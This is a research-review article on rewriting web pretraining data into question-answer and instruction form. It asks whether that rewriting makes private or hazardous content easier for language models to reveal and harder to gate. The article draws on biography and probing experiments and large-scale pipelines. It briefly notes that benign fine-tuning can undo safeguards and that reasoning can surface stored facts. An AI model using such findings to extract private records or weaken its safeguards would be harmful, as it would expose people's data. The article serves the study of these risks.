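# Instruction-Formatted Pretraining Data and the Reproduction of Sensitive Content

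## The question and the training stages behind it

Instruction-formatted data is training text laid out as a request followed by a response, such as a question with its answer. Most of the web consists instead of articles, forum threads, manuals and books, and developers of large language models long trained on that text in largely unaltered form. Increasingly, they first use another language model to restate each document as questions and answers, a tutorial, or an instruction with its response. They hope this step, known as rewriting, will make the knowledge in the text more useful, since people mostly use language models by asking them things.

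The same web text also contains material a developer does not want a model to give out, such as medical details about private people or instructions for making a weapon. Rewriting the text may make this material easier to get from the model too, and may make later safety training harder.

### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, begins its account with data collection and curation, in which teams gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Pretraining follows, the first and largest training stage. The model receives a very large body of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's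 parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Many developers now add a second stage, mid-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. Their working definition is any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter, in which training continues on general web text with more specialised data mixed in. The specialised data often includes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted data, in proportions that vary by developer. The model still learns by next-token prediction. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, also describe the stage as a bridge,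 and say that developers use it to strengthen abilities such as reasoning and handling long documents.

After pretraining and any mid-training, a model is a base model, which completes text. Given a quiz question, it may give the answer, but it may also continue with a second question, because web pages with quizzes often list several questions in a row. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, attribute base models' difficulty in following instructions to this mismatch between completing text and carrying out a request.

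Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and preference training, which rewards the kinds of response that people prefer. It also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until the model behaves as they want. In the older approach, developers used instruction-formatted data only in post-training, in comparatively small amounts, after the model had acquired most of its knowledge from ordinary prose. Rewriting documents into this format introduces it earlier, while the model is acquiring that knowledge.

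### Two claims about the format

The question involves two separate claims. The first is that elicitation, or getting a model to state something it learned in training, is easier if the training data presented that knowledge in instruction format. In line with this claim, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) advised developers in *Physics of Language Models* to rewrite pretraining data using small auxiliary models and to include question-and-answer data in pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning.

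The second claim is that sensitive content is harder to gate if the model saw it in instruction format. Gating is later training that aims to stop a model from giving out content it has learned. Part of the background is the argument, summarized in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) as "alignment is not unlearning", that later training redirects or suppresses what a model has learned but leaves the underlying capability in place. That argument applies to anything learned in pretraining, whatever its format, so the gating claim needs a further premise that the format itself changes how hard the content is to suppress.

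The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Safety training might suppress an easily elicited answer as completely as one that was hard to elicit. A direct test of the gating claim would train otherwise identical models on the same facts in different formats, give each model the same safety training, and then try to extract the facts. Researchers have mostly run the parts of this experiment separately, so evidence for easier elicitation supports the gating claim only by inference.

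### One clinic record in four forms

To compare the formats, suppose a page from a clinic's files leaked onto the web and a developer's crawler collected it. The table shows an invented page of this kind as prose, two ways a rewriting model might restate it, and a refusal that safety training might use. Each row is a single stretch of training text, split where a user's input would end and the model's output would begin.

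| Form | Opening | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Tobias Renwick, 52, came to the Harrow Lane clinic on 3 May with numbness in both feet. | Dr Osei diagnosed type 2 diabetes and prescribed metformin. |
| Question-answer pair | What condition does Tobias Renwick, a patient at the Harrow Lane clinic, have? | Type 2 diabetes. |
| Instruction with response | Summarise Tobias Renwick's visit to the Harrow Lane clinic for a doctor who is new to the case. | Mr Renwick, 52, reported numbness in both feet. Dr Osei found type 2 diabetes and started him on metformin. |
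| Request with refusal | Tell me what illness Tobias Renwick has. | I can't share a private person's medical details. Mr Renwick can ask the clinic for a copy of his own records. |

A model trained on some of these rows might do four different things with the record, but studies often measure only one or two.

The most basic is to store the fact, which means the model's parameters carry some link between Renwick and diabetes, however the training data expressed it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge in roughly this way, as stored information "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered". By that definition, knowledge is the link between Paris and France as its capital and country, while remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorization. Researchers cannot look up a stored fact in the parameters as they would in a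 database, so they have to infer it from the model's outputs or internal activity.

The model might also continue a memorized passage. Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce training text word for word. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for it by cutting a training text into a prefix and a suffix, giving the model the prefix, and checking whether it generates the suffix. Here, a tester would enter the first sentence of the prose record and look for the second. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses the same exact-match definition and distinguishes this kind of exposure from disclosure about a person or other entity. The distinction matters for Renwick because a model could get one word of the suffix wrong, fail the test, and still reveal his illness.

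Answering a question about the fact is a separate ability. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the term "factual memorization" for when a model can answer questions about facts it has seen only inside documents. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model that might correctly complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but be unable to answer when asked which city he was born in. Instruction formatting makes the two abilities somewhat harder to tell apart. If the second row of the table was in the training data, a model that answers that exact question correctly may only be continuing a memorized string. To find out whether the model can use the fact more flexibly, a tester would have to rephrase the question, for example as "Does Renwick need to watch his blood sugar?"

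Finally, the model might decline to answer, which it could do whether or not it had stored the fact. The fourth row contains Renwick's name but not his diagnosis, so a model trained on that row alone would refuse without having stored the diagnosis. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to evaluations that treat a missing answer as proof of forgetting, since a model can withhold information under one set of prompts and still retain the influence of the data.

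### The loss on a question-answer pair

The case for the elicitation claim starts from the quantity that training minimises. Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $p_\theta$ stand for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, given everything before it. Now let the text be a question $q$ with $m$ tokens followed by an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens. The sum splits in two:

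$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(q_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

The second sum equals $-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer given the question. Suppose "type 2 diabetes" takes three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn after the question about Renwick. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.09 and adds about 2.41 to the loss. If training raises the first probability to 0.8, the probability of the answer rises to 0.36 and the amount it adds to the loss falls to about 1.02.

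A user who later types the same question supplies the same $q$, and the model draws its reply from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$, the distribution that training adjusted. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) make the same point in *FineInstructions*, where they rewrite web documents into question-answer pairs and describe such data as more "in-distribution" with the way people use language models. Instruction tuning adjusts the same distribution. As Chatterjee and colleagues explain, its conventional loss gives the prompt tokens zero weight and counts only the response, while the pretraining objective counts both equally. For the answer tokens, pretraining on a question-answer pair therefore pushes the model in the same direction as instruction tuning would, but earlier and potentially on far more text.

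Training on the original prose record directly raises the probability of "type 2 diabetes" only after the words "Dr Osei diagnosed", in a context that also mentions numb feet and a date in May. A user's question is a different context. Because the model uses the same parameters for both, training on the record can also raise the probability of the right answer to the question, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

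The formula is less helpful for the gating claim. Safety training, in the fourth row, applies the same loss with a refusal $r$ in place of the answer. The probabilities of all possible replies to a question add up to 1, so raising $p_\theta(r \mid q)$ lowers the total probability of the other replies, possibly including the answer. Instruction formatting could make suppressing the answer harder, because the answer has become likely after many phrasings of the question and safety training has to reach all of them. It could also make suppression easier, because refusal examples are themselves requests with responses and so act on the contexts in which formatted knowledge tends to surface, whereas a passage memorized as prose may remain available to anyone who pastes in its first sentence. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

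### Testing whether a gate holds

Refusal training and unlearning are two ways to gate content. Unlearning commonly means any training or editing that aims to remove or suppress particular knowledge in a trained model. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where a developer specifies a "forget set" $F$ within the training data $D$ and produces a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on $D$ without $F$. They also point out that even the retrained model may still answer questions about $F$ if the same information appears elsewhere in the data. Rewriting creates this situation, because deleting Renwick's original record accomplishes little if the question-answer pair derived from it remains in the corpus.

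Developers can also introduce refusals before post-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares runs that add refusals and other safety-oriented data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%.

Tests of whether safety training has worked often report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. A model that fulfils 30 requests out of 200 has a rate of 15%. Base models complete text, so Maini and colleagues reword each request as the opening of a passage and check whether the model continues it.

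Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, without any focus on safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which such training partly undid a model's safeguards. Testers therefore often measure attack success rate before and after benign fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of sensitive content

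Sensitive content is content that a developer does not want a model to give out. The three main kinds are hazardous technical knowledge, personal data and copyrighted text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions all three among the problems that data curation can reduce. They differ in what has to stay hidden, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes several of the differences.

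US copyright law protects original expression but not facts or ideas, so turning a chapter of a novel into questions about its plot could ease a copyright problem, at least where little of the author's expression survives. Avoiding exact copies is not always enough, because courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar". The same treatment would not protect Renwick, because his diagnosis is equally private in any wording. It might even harm him by placing his name directly next to his illness and leaving out the rest of the visit.

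Personal data often consists of discrete items, such as a phone number or a date of birth, which a developer can try to find and delete from a training set. But Cooper and colleagues describe how a model could reveal something about a person whose records were not in its training data. If that data covers many similar people, and a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model may generalise to a correct statement about the person's health.

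Hazardous knowledge is usually harder to isolate. A developer can delete a specific paper on designing viruses, but a general understanding of how to synthesise a toxic molecule may come from chemistry in thousands of harmless documents. What counts as hazardous is also a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must not help with bomb-making should block only step-by-step instructions or also a broader range of relevant chemistry.

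For these reasons, a result on one kind of content may not apply to another. A drop in word-for-word copying from novels is relevant to copyright, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer a question about a patient. Experiments on invented people and their birthdays resemble the case of personal data, where a single short answer is either right or wrong. They are a weaker guide to hazardous knowledge, which a model may piece together from many sources and which can help an attacker even when the answer is incomplete.

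## Invented biographies: when a stored fact can be retrieved by a question

When a language model correctly answers a question about Abraham Lincoln, it is often unclear whether it extracted the fact from a biography or only repeated a memorized answer. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing people and controlling all the training text about them. The researchers could then decide how often a fact appeared, in how many wordings, and whether the training data included any questions about it.

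### One hundred thousand people

The data set covers 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program drew the first five independently at random, so knowing where someone studied doesn't help in guessing their employer. The city of work is the city where the employer has its headquarters.

In the basic version, each person has one biography of six sentences, one for each attribute, always in the order above. For each sentence, the program picked one of roughly 50 templates. One biography gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date as October 2, 1996, and continues, "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." Her name appears only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, a language model from Meta, write a biography of each person from the same attributes. Its prose was looser,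 and the order of the facts varied from person to person.

Each person also has six questions, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and an answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly. The models were trained on the questions about half of the people and then tested on the questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of this second half but no questions about them, so a correct answer had to come from the biography or a lucky guess.

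Allen-Zhu and Li compared two training schedules. The first follows the usual order of pretraining on biographies alone, then fine-tuning on questions. The second, called mixed training, includes both biographies and questions from the start of pretraining. The main models had 124 million parameters, or 302 million for the Llama-written text, which is tiny by current standards. They started from random parameters and were trained on no other data, so they had no earlier exposure to questions.

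### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

With mixed training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the second half of the people when the biographies came from templates, and 77.7% when Llama had written them. With the usual training order, accuracy was only 9.7% on the template text.

The models had learned the biographies. After pretraining, they predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy when given the biography up to that point. Fine-tuning taught them to answer the training questions almost perfectly. A model could therefore recite Forger's biography and answer questions about thousands of other people, yet be unable to name her employer when asked.

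A larger model, with 682 million parameters, did no better even after going over the biographies 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small add-on. It raised the scores only slightly, so the cause was not simply that fine-tuning had erased the biographies.

Even the figure of 9.7% overstates the typical result. It is an average over the six attributes, and birth dates, at 33%, account for more than half of the total. The other five averaged about 5%. For one of those five, the city of work, a model could score 13.7% by always answering New York.

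Birth dates did better because of their position. In every biography the date is the first attribute after the name, so the model learned to produce it from little more than the name. By the time it had to predict the employer, it had also read a date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. In the notation of the previous section, training on the biography raises

$$p_\theta(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, date, birth city, university, field}),$$

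while a user who asks about Forger's job needs a high value of

$$p_\theta(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, question}).$$

A single fixed text does not force the model to make the second probability high. The date, birth city, university and field together almost always identify one person, so the model can learn to predict the employer from them without associating it with the name.

### Varied wording and early questions

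In the next experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the usual order of training but changed the biographies. They gave each person several differently worded biographies, shuffled the sentences, or did both. The table shows the main results for the template text, with mixed training in the last row for comparison.

| Biographies for each person | When the questions came | Accuracy on people without training questions |
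|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | After pretraining | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | After pretraining | 4.4% |
| Five with new wording, in the standard order | After pretraining | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | After pretraining | 70% |
| Five with new wording, each shuffled | After pretraining | 96.6% |
| One, in the standard order | During pretraining | 86.6% |

The models with five biographies per person trained for the same number of steps as the models with one, so each text appeared about a fifth as often as it would have if it were the person's only biography. The improvement came from the variety of the texts.

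The order of the facts mattered more than the wording. Accuracy was 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences, against 41% with five new wordings in a fixed order. This fits the explanation above, because shuffling changes which details come before the employer and leaves the name as the only constant clue. Shuffling a single biography lowered accuracy, presumably because each person still had only one text and most birth dates were no longer next to the name. Adding a French translation, which changes nearly every word, raised accuracy to about 40%.

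Either varied wording or the question format can therefore make a stored fact retrievable by a question. Five varied biographies were enough without any questions in pretraining, and early questions were enough without varied biographies. Combining the two added little, since extra versions of the biographies made little difference in mixed training. Turning a web page into questions and answers changes both its wording and its format, so better answers after such rewriting don't by themselves show that the format was responsible.

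Mixed training also does not isolate the effect of the question format. For the people with training questions, each question restated a fact from the biography, so the training data contained that fact in a second wording. Questions also made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than in an ordinary corpus. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the tokens used to train the original Llama came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Smaller shares of questions gave lower accuracy, especially when the biographies had little variety.

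The mixed models first learned facts from the questions, then used those facts to memorize the biographies of the same people. They took noticeably longer to memorize everyone else's biographies, and only then began to answer questions about those people correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers first and uses the textbook to look up answers.

A purer test would use five prose biographies for one group of people and five sets of questions for another, with the same number of tokens for each. The experiment also leaves out what a rewriting pipeline does most directly, which is to write questions about the same facts that a user might later ask for. The people in the test appeared only in prose, and their facts became easier to retrieve because the model had been trained on questions about other people.

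### What the probes found at the person's name

To see why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. At a given token, the last layer of the 124-million-parameter model produces a vector $h$ of 768 numbers. The probe computes $Wh + b$, which gives a score for every possible employer, and picks the employer with the highest score. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ but leaves the model frozen, apart from a small change to the layer that converts tokens into vectors. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the model has most likely made the fact available at that token.

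The first experiment ran biographies through the model and placed probes just before each of the six attributes. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at the earlier points, hardly better than always naming the most common employer. Its accuracy jumped to nearly 100% only at the last token before the employer's name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy for all six attributes was close to 100% at the first point, before the text had mentioned any of them.

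In the second experiment, the model received only a person's full name. Across the versions of the data, the accuracy of these probes closely followed the accuracy of the answers after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could teach the model to state an attribute if a probe could read it from the name alone, but no fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried worked when the probe failed.

Another data set varied the wording but kept the attributes in three fixed pairs, with the university always before the field of study, for example. Probes predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared, even though other parts of the biography were in random order. Rewording a document without reordering it may therefore leave the retrieval of some facts dependent on the facts next to them.

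Both kinds of model had stored Forger's employer in their parameters, but one could retrieve it from her name alone, while the other needed most of her biography. Similarly, if a model has seen the clinic record from the previous section in only one form, someone who already has the first sentence, with the date and the mention of numb feet, could perhaps get the diagnosis out of it, but someone with only Renwick's name could not. If a developer then adds several rewritten versions of the record to the training data, the name may become enough.

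Allen-Zhu and Li did no safety training, so their probes can't show whether a fact attached to a name is harder to block with refusals than one attached to a passage. It could even be easier, if a refusal triggered by the name blocked most of the prompts that would retrieve the fact.

### Varied text about some people exposes others

On the real web, some people appear in thousands of documents and others in one. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, who each had five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000, called the minority group, each kept a single shuffled biography. They pretrained the model on both groups, then trained it on questions about celebrities only and tested it on questions about the minority group.

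Adding the celebrities' biographies to the training data raised accuracy on the minority from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% for the Llama-written biographies. The text about the minority was identical either way, and the model never trained on a question about any of them. With the celebrities included, probes could read the minority's attributes, like the celebrities', at or near the name. The varied text about celebrities had apparently taught the model a general way of storing biographies, which it also applied to people with only one biography each.

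This suggests that leaving a sensitive document out of the rewriting protects it only weakly. Suppose a developer rewrites a large collection of medical case reports but leaves out any that name a patient. Renwick's record would then stay in the corpus as a single piece of prose. The celebrity result suggests that the model might still learn to retrieve his diagnosis from his name, because it has seen many similar records in varied forms. The web's many accounts of public figures may have some of this effect even without rewriting.

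The effect has limits. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with a large collection of Wikipedia articles and books, the model learned better English but still couldn't extract facts about the minority. The gain was also smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, such as when the minority's sentences kept a fixed order and the celebrities' did not. The effect seems to require similar documents, and nobody has established how similar a leaked record and a rewritten corpus would have to be.

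Larger models show a modest version of the same pattern at the fine-tuning stage. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on factual questions. They trained one version of each model on the half of the facts it had stored best and another on the half it had stored least well. The versions trained on the best-stored facts scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher on three sets of test questions.

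Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on facts it barely knows learns to guess from the type of question. Asked for someone's occupation, it answers "actor" largely regardless of the name. In a simulation where the model had memorized every fact, this habit still stopped it from giving some of the right answers. The researchers changed only the fine-tuning questions, not the pretraining, which may be why their gains are much smaller than the celebrity effect. But in both cases, training on famous subjects helps with obscure ones.

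### Models that have already read the web

The near-total failure in the biography experiments depended on using models that had never seen a question, whereas commercial base models have seen millions. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, an older Meta model. The study used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which the model could not have read. The test used 256 articles about films, and another 1,720 articles came with training questions, about five each.

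Before any new training, the two versions answered 9.5% and 17.2% of the questions about the test films. The usual order of training, on all the documents and then on the questions, raised this to 30.3% and 46.4%. Mixing the documents and questions together gave 39.4% and 57.1%. The best of these schedules trained the model first on the questions and their articles, then on the test articles, and reached 45.4% and 62.7%.

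The order of training therefore matters for pretrained models as well, though it no longer determines whether training succeeds or fails. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already gained some ability to answer from memory because its pretraining data contained both documents and questions, in effect a diluted form of mixed training. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the template biographies alone, it reached an accuracy of 29.6%, compared with 58.1% when it was first trained on Wikipedia questions and articles.

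This practice included no questions about the test films or the invented people. Adding questions and answers to pretraining may therefore make it easier to retrieve facts from documents the model learns later, including prose that nobody has rewritten. This would help a company keep a model up to date, but it would also make any private records in those documents easier to retrieve.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, challenge the idea that models can't answer questions about facts they memorized word for word. They made pretrained models memorize invented facts written as a name, a nonsense token and an answer, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where the token stood for a relation such as "mother". After 20 passes over 100 facts for each of five relations, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about them. After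 one pass of fine-tuning on half the facts, using a single wording of the question, its accuracy on the other half rose to 76%.

In a test with facts about authors, the model answered reworded questions more accurately when it had memorized the facts more heavily. Its accuracy was 35% after three passes over the facts before the question stage, 89% after six and 98% after 20. This is evidence against the idea that rote learning makes facts harder to retrieve.

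The two sets of results are compatible given where the fact appears in the text. In the nonsense strings, the answer comes almost directly after the name, as the birth date does in the biographies, and birth dates were the only attribute that the single-biography models could partly retrieve. Wu and colleagues also used the same token for every fact of one kind, so the model could link later questions to that token. When the model memorized bare pairs of names and answers without the token, it could not generalise.

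Leaked data often has this layout. A row in a hospital spreadsheet, for example, might consist of a name, a column label and a diagnosis. If the finding carries over, a model trained on such a row could learn to retrieve the diagnosis by name without the row being rewritten, and brief training on a few harmless questions might be enough to make it do so. Rewriting would do more to make the diagnosis retrievable from a narrative record, where it follows several other details.

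### Common facts and rare ones

Web text repeats famous facts in many wordings, so it already supplies much of the variety that the five biographies provided. Large models should therefore retrieve common facts easily and have more trouble with rare ones, even when they have stored both.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing piece. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the missing piece in different wordings, and two gave that piece and asked for the subject. A model counted as able to recall the fact only if it got most of its attempts right on each of the four questions.

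Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Recall differed far more between the two groups. When the model had to reply without intermediate reasoning, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

This looks like a mild form of what happened to people with a single biography, but the comparison is indirect because page views are only a rough guide to how many differently worded texts in the training data mention a fact. The wording of the question also made no significant difference in any of the 104 tests that Calderon and colleagues ran, so these models are less brittle than the small ones. Even the obscure pages are part of Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training, whereas a private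 person's medical record might not be stored at all.

Poor recall in a quick test does not protect a sensitive fact, which may still surface when the model can reason before answering. Writing out intermediate reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Models built for such reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

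Together with the biography experiments, these figures suggest that rewriting could improve recall most for rare facts, because their recall has the most room to improve. This is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues did not rewrite any training data. A direct test would have to apply the same rewriting to common and rare facts in one corpus.

### Teaching documents as questions and instructions

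Several research groups have tried to teach existing models new documents by rewriting the documents as questions or instructions. Of these studies, *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) comes closest to testing format alone. It reports about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, using facts about real and fictional subjects. The same facts appeared as direct questions and answers, longer conversations, Wikipedia-style articles or reasoning problems, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in each format.

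Questions and answers were among the most effective training formats, and articles were among the least. Each format largely did best on tests that resembled it, but question-and-answer training beat article training not only on questions but also on tests that asked the model to complete an article or fill in a missing passage. The main exception was multi-step reasoning, where training on reasoning problems worked better than training on plain questions.

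This result is limited evidence about instruction formatting, for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues print a sample article as the model's reply to a user who asks to hear about a plant in its natural habitat, which already counts as instruction-formatted data by the definition used here. The comparison was therefore between narrow questions with short answers and a broad request with a long answer, so the benefit may come from isolating one fact at a time. They also caution that their experiments concern fine-tuning on small data sets and do not directly show what would happen in pretraining.

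In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) built a full method for converting documents into instruction data. A language model lists the people, companies and other entities in a document, extracts every fact about them, and rewrites each fact so that it names its subject. It then removes duplicates and paraphrases the facts that remain. Finally, a simple program puts a generic request before each fact, such as "Tell me a fact about [name]."

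The method was tested on 23 invented companies, each with an overview, a product catalogue and a financial report, and on rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. The table gives the percentage of questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly. The fourth row covers the approach in which a language model wrote new text about how pairs and triplets of entities in a document relate to each other (only pairs for the Wikipedia pages).

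| Training data | Invented companies | Rare Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| Documents rephrased 100 times | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| New text about related entities | 53.5% | 73.4% |
| Facts as instructions | 81.8% | 76.8% |

Compared with training on the original documents, the instructions added 77.6 points for the companies, which the model had never seen, and 36.3 points for the Wikipedia facts, which it had probably seen a few times. This is consistent with rewriting helping most where the existing text varies least, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

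The weak result for rephrased documents is harder to reconcile with the biographies, where five versions were enough. One possible reason is that each biography had only six facts and the small models were trained on text about each person hundreds of times. Another is that rephrasing a long report still leaves most facts far from the company's name. The instructions put the name in the request and a single fact in the response, which trains the link that probing showed to be decisive.

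Ovadia and colleagues did not measure how much the request contributes. Their method also isolates the facts, names the subject each time and adds paraphrases, and any of these could account for much of the gain. When they varied the number of paraphrases, accuracy rose with each one until it began to level off at about three. They did not report training on the same short sentences without the requests, which would have separated the effect of the format from the effects of the other changes.

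Turning a document into questions can also lose some of its content, because a model that trains only on questions learns only the facts that somebody chose to ask about. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Inject, Align, Recover* by comparing training on questions alone with a staged method, using questions drawn from two large document collections. In the staged method, the model first learns to reproduce the documents through exercises such as continuing a document, rebuilding it from a summary or writing it out in response to a general instruction. It then trains on the same questions. A last stage blends the new parameters with the original ones to restore abilities that the training has damaged.

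Before that last stage, the staged method gave more correct answers to new questions in all eight combinations of model and collection, by 0.4 to 7.7 points. These comparisons used the best of several mixtures of exercises for each combination, which favours the staged method somewhat. The staged method also processed more text. When Kou and colleagues trained the question-only models on repeated questions until the training token counts matched, the complete staged method scored higher in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.4% with questions alone and 36.5% with the staged method.

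The original documents usually still add something to training when a developer has questions about them, so checking only the generated questions is not enough to contain sensitive content. If the pipeline writes no question about Renwick's diagnosis but keeps his record in the training data, the model can still learn the diagnosis from the record, and questions about other patients may teach it how to answer when someone asks about his.

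## Turning web documents into instructions at scale

Most of the experiments so far used invented facts or fairly small sets of documents. FineInstructions, which Patel and colleagues introduced in January 2026, applies the same idea to ordinary web text and produces enough questions and answers to pretrain a model on them alone. The method is also a useful case for the gating question, because a sensitive passage can pass through every step without anyone reading the result.

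### From a user's question to a training pair

The pipeline starts with about 21.5 million real user requests, which Patel and colleagues collected mostly from forums, search engines and chatbot logs. They removed harmful requests with OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated content classifier, as well as requests that overlapped with common benchmarks. About 18 million requests remained for the next step.

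A small language model then turned each request into a template by replacing its specific details with general descriptions of them. One template in the paper reads "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" For each template, the model also described the kind of document that could fill the gaps and supply an answer.

To match templates with web pages, another model converts pages and descriptions into vectors, and the pipeline pairs those whose vectors are similar enough. A single vector would blur the details of a long page, so the model computes one for the whole page and five more for different regions of it. If the page has $T$ tokens, region $k$ is centred on token $c_k = kT/6$, and the token at position $t$ counts in proportion to

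$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-c_k}{0.05\,T}\right)^2\right).$$

A token 5% of the page's length from the centre gets about 61% of the central token's weight, and one 15% away gets about 1%. A detail halfway down a long page can therefore match a template even when the rest of the page is about something else.

Next, a 3-billion-parameter model fills the gaps in the template and answers the request. At least 80% of the answer must be excerpts from the page, though the model may rephrase slightly or add a few opening words. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a simple program copies the text in between. Finally, a judge model rates how well each answer addresses the request from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps pairs that score 4 or more.

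One of the paper's examples starts from an old mailing-list exchange about diabetes, in which a participant describes a recent dental check-up. The template above becomes "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer mentions gum disease and "xerosomia (xerostomia, dry mouth)this results in" more cavities. The misspelling and the missing space come from the page. The answer leaves out the participant's dental history.

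Patel and colleagues limited the combined length of the pairs from each page to roughly the length of the page, which left about three pairs per page. A language model classified about 10% of the more than one billion pairs as medical and 15% as about personal life. About half of the pairs used templates from a single collection of search-engine questions, so the data consists largely of the short factual questions people type into a search engine.

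### Earlier methods and where they put the question

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes one early method, Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), which paraphrases web pages in styles such as Wikipedia articles or questions and answers and mixes the paraphrases with real text.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), at the chip company NVIDIA, took this much further in *Nemotron-CC*. Their data set has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model wrote 1.9 trillion. They used several prompts on pages that scored well on quality. One produced about 500 billion tokens of varied questions with answers, and another produced about 203 billion tokens of organized lists of key facts.

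In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) built an "instruction synthesizer" by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on existing data sets that pair a text with tasks about it. The model wrote about five instruction-response pairs for each new text, producing 200 million pairs from 40 million web texts. GPT-4 rated 77.5% of the responses in a sample as accurate.

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead looked for pairs that people had already published. They found 18 million web documents, many from educational sites, and extracted about 5 million candidate pairs. They then used language models to clean up the pairs and add missing explanations, for a final set of 10 million. Fine-tuning on this set raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 11.2% to 36.7% on a test of competition mathematics. The web evidently already contains a good deal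 of instruction-formatted text, so in experiments that compare "raw" with "rewritten" text, the raw text also has some of this format, though much less than the rewritten text.

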